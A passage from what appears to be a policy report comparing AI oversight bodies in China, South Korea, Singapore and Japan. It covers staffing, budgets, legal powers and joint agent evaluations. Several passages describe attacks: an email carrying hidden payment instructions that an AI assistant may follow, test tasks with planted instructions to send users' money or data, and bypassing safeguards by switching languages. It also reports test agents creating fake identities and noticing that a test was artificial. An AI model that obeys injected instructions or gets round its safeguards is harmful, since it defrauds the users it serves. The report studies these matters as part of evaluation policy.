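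Sheehan seems to be right about the generative AI filing. Bit Wise's interviews support his account, since officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing and the local registration of applications much better. These lighter procedures are also becoming more important. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications while the CAC completed 133 filings, so most newly approved products took the easier route. The gap in oversight is smaller than it appears, because each registered application depends on a model that has already completed the stricter filing.

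Sheehan is less sure that officials understand what they receive. He and Du also observed in 2022 that the registry leaves the government to define security and risk, and does not invite citizens to judge whether an algorithm is biased. The people Bit Wise interviewed expected chatbot tests to focus mainly on content.

None of the 31 risks listed in the standard is a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon. A tester could fail a chatbot for explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the list includes endangering national security and "other content prohibited by laws". But the test would show only that the chatbot had given such an answer, not how much the answer would help a competent chemist.

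In the 2024 version, TC260 advised companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to consider whether their models could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or threshold to this advice. The 2025 standard contains no such passage in its requirements for data, models or services. TC260 may have decided that the subject belonged in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which does cover it. But the framework is not binding, and companies are more likely to prepare for risks they expect to be tested on.

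Filing seems mainly to measure compliance, much of it political, and to give officials technical insight as a by-product. Officials learn which companies have public models, what data the companies say they used and how the chatbots respond to sensitive questions, but they learn little about what the models could do without their safeguards.

The CAC could start testing for dangerous abilities more easily than most regulators could. It already sees models before launch, receives a file on each one and can withhold a registration number indefinitely. It would need specialists and versions of the models without safeguards, but probably no new law. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders often dismissed as futile but officials gradually tightened until they worked.

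The Interim Measures are also limited in scope. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. If a Chinese company's agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the model might never have been through the filing process. Some companies may also launch abroad first while they wait for a filing number, or concentrate on business customers, for whom the requirements are lighter.

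## South Korea: a general AI law served by a state research institute

South Korea's AI regulator, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), gets technical help from a research institute, as the CAC does. The institute had just six people evaluating models in September 2026. MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act, a general AI law in force since January 22, 2026. Its officials can enter a company's offices and examine its records, but the ministry has promised to investigate only in exceptional cases until at least January 2027. MSIT is also responsible for promoting Korean AI, so it has to inspect companies it wants to succeed.

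### Safety duties for the largest models

Under the Act, providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes some software for hiring and loans, need a risk management plan, human supervision and records that they keep for five years. Article 32 adds safety duties for the models that took the most computing power to train. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act and its enforcement decree, these duties apply only if a model meets three conditions:

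- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total
- it uses cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights

The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the minister. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that adds rules on incident management and reporting deadlines.

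Asia Economy reports that the computing threshold follows an American national security memorandum. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the EU's systemic risk rules but have no safety duties in South Korea. Whether a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations had safety duties in South Korea would depend on how MSIT judged the other two conditions.

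When the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for Article 32, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung also wrote that no "superintelligent" AI of around 10^26 operations existed, as ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026) reports. If he meant that no model had used that much computing power, he was probably wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Kim's statement is easier to defend, since MSIT can argue that Grok 3 fails one of the other conditions. But those conditions are vague enough for MSIT to decide whether Article 32 applies to anyone. It is unclear whether any developer has submitted a report under it.

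### A maximum fine of about $20,000

MSIT can fine a developer for a poor risk assessment only if the developer ignores a corrective order. It can also fine companies that fail to tell users a product uses AI, and large foreign providers that fail to appoint a representative in South Korea. The maximum fine in each case is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

A foreign provider needs a representative in South Korea if, for example, its AI business had revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year or its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.3% of the first threshold and 0.003% of the second. A company that meets the second threshold would probably spend more than that on legal advice about the order. The EU's AI Office can fine even a small developer up to €15 million.

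MSIT won't normally impose these fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, and officials have said they may extend this grace period. Accounts differ on whether the grace period also rules out investigations. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that there will be none, but Shin & Kim and ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) mention exceptions for cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Without such exceptions, MSIT would have to wait until 2027 to investigate even a fatal accident.

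### Powers of inspection

Article 40 lets MSIT investigate companies it suspects of breaking the rules on labelling, large models or high-impact AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, officials can inspect a company's premises, examine its business records and make it hand over relevant data. They could use these powers to check whether a developer carried out the tests it described in its report. It is less clear whether they could test the model themselves, as the AI Office can. Inspecting premises would achieve little if a foreign developer had only a representative in Seoul and kept its models on servers in California.

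MSIT added Article 40 to the bill on November 21, 2024, the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved it. Asia Economy reports that the ministry told lawmakers it needed the investigative power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes, and that they passed it without much discussion. Start-ups later objected. One representative said in Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* that responding to a malicious complaint could destroy a company with no legal team. The ministry then planned exceptions for complaints without a legitimate purpose and cases where it already had enough evidence. In October 2025 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament he was considering a grace period for investigations, according to Asia Economy.

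There is no sign that MSIT had used Article 40 by November 2026. This is weak evidence that the ministry is unwilling to use it, since it had announced that it would hold back. Its officials have been advising companies instead. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports 552 consultations in roughly the help desk's first ten weeks.

It is unclear how many people MSIT could assign to inspections. In April 2025 a single official was drafting the enforcement decree with a lawyer's help, according to a technology company executive quoted in Asia Economy's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reports that the ministry estimates the Act covers about 1,800 companies. MSIT will need staff who can identify which of these companies need inspecting, though most never will.

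### Six evaluators at ETRI

The Korea AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute with its own AI laboratories. It opened in November 2024, before parliament passed the Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a legal basis. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the start that it was "not a regulatory agency," and it does not enforce the Act.

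According to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the government planned to open the institute with 10 people from ETRI and some from other institutions, then hire about 20 more. The institute would have separate divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* gives the staff numbers at launch, and Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) gives the most recent count.

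| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 8 | ETRI staff working at the institute |
| January 2025 | 18 | Planned staff |
| No date given | About 30 | Planned staff in the long run |
| September 28, 2026 | 6 | Staff who evaluate models |

The last figure leaves out policy researchers and other staff, so it does not mean that the institute has shrunk. The institute's total staff in 2026 is unclear. If it had reached its target of 30, about one in five would be testing models.

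Edaily's headline compares the Korean institute's six evaluators with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. The American figure is plausible given CAISI's budget. The British figure is about twice the number of technical staff that AISI reports, so it probably includes other employees. Even so, AISI's technical staff of about 100 is roughly 17 times the number of Korean evaluators.

Some of the Korea AI Safety Institute's researchers come on loan from ETRI, and others apply through ETRI's recruitment site. Loans are a quick way to staff a new body and carry little risk for researchers who can return to their old jobs, but the institute may lose them just as they become familiar with the work. The institute's *AISI Career* page asks for people who can test language models and bypass their safeguards. It also welcomes experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and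 health care, where engineers have long had to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it.

The page lists no salaries, and it is unclear whether the institute can pay more than ETRI's other laboratories. In 2024, looser rules for public research institutes made it easier to recruit well-known people. ETRI's president hinted that the first director might be Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the internet company Naver, according to Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, but the job went to Kim.

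The institute's budget is also unclear, but Edaily reports that it has far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. MSIT plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on all its AI safety and trust work in 2027. That is more than CAISI's operating budget, but the institute will probably get only part of the money.

The institute also helps companies protect their own systems. In February 2026 it held a three-day workshop with RAND and MITRE, two American research organisations, for about 60 people from 17 companies and four public bodies. Companies also had one-to-one sessions with the American experts. ZDNet Korea's *AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조* (2026) describes one of the attacks discussed there. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions about where to send money. An AI assistant that later reads the inbox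 to help with a payment may follow those instructions and supply the attacker's account details for the payment. It is unclear how many frontier models the institute itself has tested.

### DeepSeek and the privacy commission

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces South Korea's privacy law, which allowed it to act on AI before the AI Basic Act took effect. In February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's app becoming famous worldwide, the PIPC announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the app. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the PIPC was concerned about possible breaches of the privacy law. The suspension came 11 months before MSIT had any powers under the AI Basic Act.

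A privacy regulator can investigate a chatbot without knowing much about the model behind it. It needs to find out what the app collects, where the data goes and whether users agreed. It can learn this from the company's documents, the app's settings and the traffic between the app and its servers, but these would not reveal the model's dangerous abilities.

The suspension applied only to new downloads, so people who already had the app kept it, and it could not affect the open-weight versions of DeepSeek's models. It was still a faster and more visible intervention than anything MSIT has done under the AI Basic Act.

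The PIPC's work on AI overlaps with MSIT's. The PIPC's plans for 2025 included on-site inspections of AI agents and a review of how AI tools for hiring and other personnel work use personal data. If hiring software rejected an applicant unfairly, the PIPC could ask whether the company was allowed to use the applicant's data, and MSIT could ask whether the company had managed the software's risks.

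Two other bodies have relevant expertise. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) handles hacking and other security incidents, and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) sets technical standards and tests products. The Act provides for the certification of AI and lets MSIT entrust tasks to other bodies, but it is unclear how far MSIT has used KISA or TTA to enforce the Act. If an AI agent broke into a Korean company, KISA would be the obvious body to trace the attack, but the people who understand how agents behave might work at ETRI.

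### A promoter that inspects

South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which MSIT issued with the presidential council on AI strategy, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Developing Korean models is one of the plan's 12 priorities. If a Korean company trained a model above the threshold with government support, MSIT would have to judge the safety of a project it had promised would succeed.

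MSIT plans to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust in 2027, according to figures obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, and reported by 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Performance and infrastructure would get more than 6 trillion won of the ministry's 9.4 trillion won budget. The ratio slightly exaggerates the difference in priority, because building data centres costs far more than testing models. But the ministry could double its safety budget by moving less than 0.5% of the money for performance and infrastructure.

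MSIT's officials openly favor promoting the industry. Kim Kyeong-man said that over 80% of the Act's provisions do so. The official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has 46 entries, and judging by the titles, no more than nine put duties on companies or deal with investigations and penalties. His figure is about right if everything else counts as promotion, including the definitions. Ryu compares the safety provisions to a car's brakes and argues that Korean companies will need safety expertise to sell abroad anyway. In September 2026, after leading American developers had called for a slower pace, Bae said that a country trying to catch up should not slow itself down. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that he wanted to accelerate research while having brakes that work.

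This defence has some merit. A ministry that works closely with developers may learn about their models sooner than a distant inspector would, and the European AI Office also combines supervision with promotion. But MSIT has a lot of discretion over whom the Act covers, and so far it has used it to exclude nearly everyone. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists employment and loan assessments among the uses that can make a system high-impact. MSIT says that such systems are not high-impact if a person makes the final decision. In January 2026, its only example of a system that might qualify was a fully self-driving vehicle.

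This interpretation matters to Korean civil society groups, which worry about people subject to AI assessments. A report by the digital rights group Jinbonet, published by the international digital rights network APC (2025), includes a chapter on the dispute over the Act and calls for safeguards on AI in welfare, such as systems that detect benefit fraud. MSIT's reading would probably leave such a system outside the high-impact rules if an official reviewed each suspected case, even if the official nearly always agreed with the software. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm, said in November 2026 that the Act also lacks adequate procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

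Other critics think the Act regulates too much. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Washington think tank ITIF, Kim and Omaar (2025) argue that putting strategy, promotion and regulation in one law lets bad rules undermine good support for industry. They think the computing threshold creates paperwork rather than real accountability. The burden on developers of large models has been light so far, with a maximum fine of $20,000 and no known inspections.

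Parliament may give the government a stronger role. Members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026. One, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). This could include dangerous models below the computing threshold. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the presidential council decided on November 6 that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, but that the council wants a separate law for defence and security. Whichever law contains the new powers, the government will need more than six evaluators to decide which models to designate.

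## Singapore: testing through a university centre and shared tools

Singapore has no general AI law, unlike South Korea, which has one but has barely enforced it. The government gives companies free tools for testing their own AI products and applies older laws when a product causes harm. A small university institute provides some of the technical expertise and has led joint tests with other countries' institutes. Most of this work concerns AI applications that businesses already use, and little of it involves frontier models.

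In May 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital policy, said the government had no immediate plans for a general AI law. She argued that existing laws, such as those on personal data and online falsehoods, already dealt with some of the harms. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*, officials can issue a correction notice for fake news regardless of how it was made. They can do this without understanding the model that generated a false story, but only after the story has appeared.

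### An institute inside a research centre

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates media and communications and promotes the digital economy. On May 22, 2024, it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre was already researching technologies for protecting data, so Singapore did not have to build a new institute.

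According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre leads the technical work. Its researchers test how models behave in different languages and how safely AI agents carry out tasks. They have worked with the Korea AI Safety Institute to study data leaks by agents, and with Canada's institute to check whether models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. They also study effects on people, such as emotional dependency on chatbots. NTU lists further projects on watermarking AI-generated content and on automating attacks on a model's safeguards.

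The institute's executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, also heads the Digital Trust Centre and is a professor and associate vice-president at NTU, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). This arrangement gives the institute easy access to academics, but it also makes the institute's size hard to estimate because it is difficult to separate from the rest of the centre.

The S$50 million associated with the institute is the Digital Trust Centre's grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant began on October 1, 2022, before the institute existed, and The Edge Markets reports that the government announced it as a five-year sum. It averages S$10 million (about US$7.7 million) a year, roughly half of CAISI's operating budget. The institute's share must be smaller, because the centre also helps companies develop products and runs a sandbox where businesses can experiment with sharing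 data. If the five years started with the grant, the money will run out in autumn 2027. It is unclear what will replace it, or whether the institute has received any other money since 2024.

The institute's page does not give a headcount. The centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust, but that is a target and covers much more than AI safety. The reports on two joint tests give a better indication of staff numbers because they seem to list contributors by country. Singapore's group appears to have 12 names in each report, nine of which are in both, for a total of 15 people. This is only a rough guide, since some of them probably work for IMDA or spend only part of their time on testing, and other staff may not have taken part.

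### Tests that companies run themselves

IMDA introduced the AI Verify toolkit in 2022 for what it calls traditional AI, such as software that sorts or scores people. Companies use it to test their own systems against principles such as safety and fairness. For example, a bank could check whether its loan software treats men and women alike.

Project Moonshot, launched in May 2024, similarly tests applications built on large language models. A business connects its application to the toolkit and chooses criteria from a list. Moonshot then runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on topics such as local languages and culture. Its attack modules try to trick the application into producing unwanted output, such as violent content. GovTech, the government's technology agency, contributed a tool that detects abusive language in Singlish, the local form of English, that a filter trained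 on American text might miss.

Self-testing has the same weakness as a developer's system card. To bring in outsiders, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, pairing 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI in fields such as finance and health care. According to a government press release in The Korea Herald, *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025), a key finding was that risks often depend on the industry, the language and the particular use. The testers therefore needed help from people who knew the business. For example, a pharmacist would know what to ask a chatbot to check whether it gives patients the wrong dose of a medicine, an error that a general test might not reveal.

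IMDA turned the lessons into a Starter Kit that explains which risks to look for and how to test for them. A second kit, for AI agents, followed on October 14, 2026. It covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including what data it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted the institute and more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Google and Microsoft, as The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports.

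Companies also need to know which testers are competent. In May 2026 Teo announced that the AI Verify Foundation would accredit testing firms for free, after assessing their technical skill, standing and finances. The co-founder of Vulcan, one interested firm, said that many testers may only run generic public prompts against a client's system (The Straits Times, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). The foundation planned to start by the end of September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

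| Scheme | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | The company | The company, unless it shares them |
| Project Moonshot | The company | The company, unless it shares them |
| Assurance pilot | A private tester | The tester and the company; IMDA's access is unclear |
| Accreditation programme | A private tester hired by the company | The tester and its client, presumably |

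None of these schemes seems to carry a penalty for a product that fails. A company whose chatbot leaks customers' details in a Moonshot test can fix the chatbot, delay it or launch it anyway. If the chatbot leaks details after launch, the company may have broken data protection law, whether or not it ran the test. IMDA can learn a lot about common problems from companies that volunteer, but very little about other companies.

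### A joint test of AI agents in nine languages

In 2025, institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents together. AISI led the part on cybersecurity and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe in detail. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools that imitated actions such as sending money. There were three kinds of task:

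- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses outright.
- The user makes a harmless request, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The user makes a harmless request with a risk in it, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

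The testers used a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, and did not name either. Singapore ran both on Moonshot and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff marked the results in their own languages.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged about 23%. Overall, the larger model did slightly better in English, but the smaller one did not. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each model attempted each task only once. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Translation errors also made some tools fail.

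The low pass rates somewhat exaggerate how dangerous the agents were. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool badly, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents also identified the situation as artificial. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, but told the user to handle such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the application had appeared real.

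Two other models also marked the agents' work. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than the humans, and both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This matters for Singapore's approach because a business that tests its product cheaply will want software to mark the answers. It should have a person check a sample, particularly in languages such as Telugu and Hindi, where the models did worst.

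Running the tests gave Singapore more influence than its size would suggest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three published joint exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models. Kenya's researchers wrote fraud tasks and marked answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. The paper argues that a country can contribute to an evaluation without gaining the ability to repeat it. Singapore can repeat the evaluation Kenya contributed to because it chose the method and has the software. France and South Korea ran variations of their own, so not every other member depended on Singapore.

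### Scholarships, GovTech and foreign researchers

Singapore has a reputation for paying public servants competitively, but it is unclear what the institute pays or whether it could match AISI's offer of up to £145,000. The institute can probably hire foreigners more easily than a ministry could, because it is part of a university.

In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The previous round, from 2019 to 2023, was over S$500 million. Some of the spending is for training researchers, and Mothership (2026) mentions PhD fellowships and accelerated master's programmes. The money is for AI research in general, so it should not count as oversight funding, though some of the graduates may later work in testing.

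GovTech has far more technical people than the institute does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, more than 1,500 of its officers use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to build and maintain digital services. Like the staff of Britain's i.AI, they build software and do not examine AI companies. Their experience is still useful for oversight because GovTech has been running trials of AI agents, and its engineers will probably discover many of the practical problems that IMDA's guidance has to cover. GovTech is also developing an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

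Foreign organisations also add to Singapore's pool of AI safety researchers. FAR.AI, an independent group that does technical research on AI safety, opened in Singapore in 2026. It has expanded its partnership with IMDA to examine the risks of advanced AI and works with the National University of Singapore, according to FutureCIO (2026). IMDA can learn from such researchers without employing them, but they can move if their funders prefer another city.

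### Applications first, frontier models later

AI Verify, Moonshot and the two kits are for organisations that build or use applications. The institute has done more work on models, though not necessarily the best ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier joint exercise, led by the institute, that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Anyone could download both models, and neither was among the most capable.

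That exercise does show how Singapore could contribute to testing frontier models. In Malay, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for something harmful. If a frontier model has the same weakness, an attacker could get round its safeguards by switching languages. AISI's red team might miss the weakness if it worked mainly in English.

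Singapore would first need access to those models, and Anthropic says it does not give the country priority access to unreleased ones. Singapore's ability to evaluate advanced AI is also limited. On October 2, 2026, Teo said the institute was still building it, with help from foreign partners and private testers (CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*). Later that month, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong acknowledged that information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers.

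### Whether testing will become compulsory

The government's position on regulation shifted during 2026. The budget promised a National AI Council and a review of regulations (finews.asia, 2026, *Singapore Bets Big on AI in 2026 Budget*). In September, Teo said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Five days later, Wong backed a statement by more than 20 leaders that called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

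Singapore had no such requirement at home. An international rule could still make sense for such a small market, because a developer could leave to avoid a strict national law but would find an international one harder to escape. Wong also proposed a small pilot in which countries would share reports of serious AI incidents, including near misses that companies do not have to report under existing rules (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

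Domestic rules have moved more slowly. In early October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). A minister told parliament on October 7 that existing guidelines and regulations also apply to AI agents, and that the government was reviewing both. On November 4 another minister said IMDA would work with industry on ways to identify agents, and would set common standards only where companies could not fill the gaps themselves (The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*).

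If the government made testing compulsory for banks or hospitals, the accreditation programme could supply the testers, so IMDA would not have to hire them all. The bank or hospital would choose and pay its own tester, which would give the tester a reason to be lenient. IMDA would therefore need a legal right to see the reports and staff who could judge them.

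## Japan, Canada and India: small institutes built on existing bodies

Japan, Canada and India built their AI safety institutes on existing organisations, as Singapore did by placing its institute inside a university centre. Japan's institute borrows staff from public bodies, Canada's pays academics through research grants, and India's gives projects to universities. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express lists all three as similar to AISI, but in April 2026 the Japanese institute had 31 people across all roles, fewer than a third as many as AISI had in technical roles alone.

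Most of the models the three countries would want to test come from abroad. In 2024, private investment in AI was about $2.9 billion in Canada, $1.2 billion in India and $0.9 billion in Japan, compared with $109 billion in the United States, according to *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026).

### Japan: 31 people and 12 ministries

Japan opened its institute in February 2024. The secretariat is inside IPA, a public technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. IPA has changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, so both names appear in documents from 2026. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the police and the agriculture ministry, take part in the institute. Its partners are five technical bodies, including IPA itself (J-AISI, 2026).

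This structure gives the institute many contacts but makes it slow. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, with several layers of governance above them. If a researcher at one partner found a serious weakness in a model, the institute might have to decide who was allowed to see the details before anyone could work on the problem.

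Some of the 31 staff also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, so there must be fewer than 31 full-time equivalents. It is unclear how many of the staff test models. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. She would have a stake in any guidance on how insurers use AI, though this is a milder conflict of interest than shares in a frontier developer such as Anthropic would be.

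### Guides, a free tool and a blunt assessment

Most of the institute's published work helps companies check their own products. One guide explains what to evaluate, and another explains how to attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 the institute added detailed procedures, based on a trial with a prototype, to the second guide. It has also published guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer.

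In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data, because companies had found it hard to turn the guides into test questions. About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss improvements. More than 30 organisations take part in separate working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

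The government is less impressed with the institute's technical abilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the institute did not have the staff or equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. NEC and other contractors built an automated tool, which the institute published under its own name. This appears to be the tool that the institute's annual report describes as its own work. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for safer Japanese-language output, which the AI safety institute shared with other countries, also under its own name. The safety institute did not look for backdoors in models or test whether models steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money.

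Having a contractor build a tool doesn't make the tool worse, but the contractor's engineers learn the most from building it, and the institute may have to pay them again when it needs changes.

Japan has more expertise than the institute's headcount suggests. J-AISI (2025) lists partners' projects that include work on automated attacks over several turns of conversation at the National Institute of Informatics and research at RIKEN on how adversarial attacks work. The Cabinet Office complained that the institute uses the results of such research without directing any of it. The partners have their own research to do, and their requests in the government's consultation included a regular meeting where they could speak frankly.

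### Investigations without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 1, 2025, relies on cooperation. According to an outline from the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025), the government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice, and companies have a duty to cooperate. The Act contains no fines, so a company that ignored the advice would mainly risk its reputation, unless it had also broken another law.

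The institute does not enforce the Act, but it plans to give technical support for investigations under Article 16, which could cover deepfakes, copyright infringement and discrimination in hiring. If officials suspected that a recruitment tool treated women unfairly, for example, the institute could test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. This would take far less expertise than testing whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons.

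In August 2026 the Cabinet Office requested ¥449 million (about $3 million at ¥150 to the dollar) for AI policy work that includes these investigations, up from ¥91 million the year before. The request also covers a review of the Act and preparations for an international AI summit, so it does not show how much the government wants to spend on investigating companies.

Like South Korea, Japan combines oversight of AI with promotion. Its national AI plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", in the English text from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), and the government has proposed a similar purpose for the safety institute. An institute with this purpose can easily justify writing guides that help companies use AI with confidence, but it may find it harder to publish a result that discourages them.

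### The plan to reach British size

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that a December 2025 draft of the national AI plan called for the institute to double its staff of about 30 "immediately". On December 19, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, the size she gave for AISI. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap is more modest.

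| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 30 | Full-time and part-time staff |
| April 2026 | 31 | Staff, including people with a second post |
| By March 2027 | 60 | Planned staff |
| By March 2029 | 100 | Planned staff |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's target |

If everything goes to plan, Japan will be halfway to Takaichi's target more than three years after she set it. The target is for total staff, and fewer than half of AISI's staff are technical.

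Japanese officials have had trouble counting other governments' staff too. The institute's annual report, dated March 31, puts CAISI's staff at about 60, while the Cabinet Office's paper of April 7 puts it at about 30, based on information from 2024. The annual report also puts the staff of the EU's AI Office at about 60, less than half the 145 that a Commission official reported in July.

To reach 60, the institute is recruiting researchers and engineers, and the government has asked ministries to lend it 13 officials for one to two years each. The Cabinet Office began sending requests in mid-February and wanted the officials to arrive between April and July. Their planned jobs, which were still under discussion, were:

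| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Planning, accounts, contracts and personnel | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI, including misuse | 1 |

Few of these jobs involve testing models. The secondees will still be useful, because the institute needs people to hire engineers and sign contracts. Even if all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would need another 16 people to reach 60.

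Limits on pay will make them hard to find. In its annual report, the institute blames its hiring difficulties on a worldwide shortage of AI specialists and on limits to what it can offer under civil service conditions. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed letting the institute pay flexible salaries above civil service levels, much as AISI does with its technical allowance. It is unclear whether the government has agreed to this.

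By July 2026 the institute had reorganised its six teams into three: one for strategy, one for evaluation and research, and one for security. Its presentation that month gave no headcount, so it is unclear how close the institute was to 60 staff.

### Where the extra money goes

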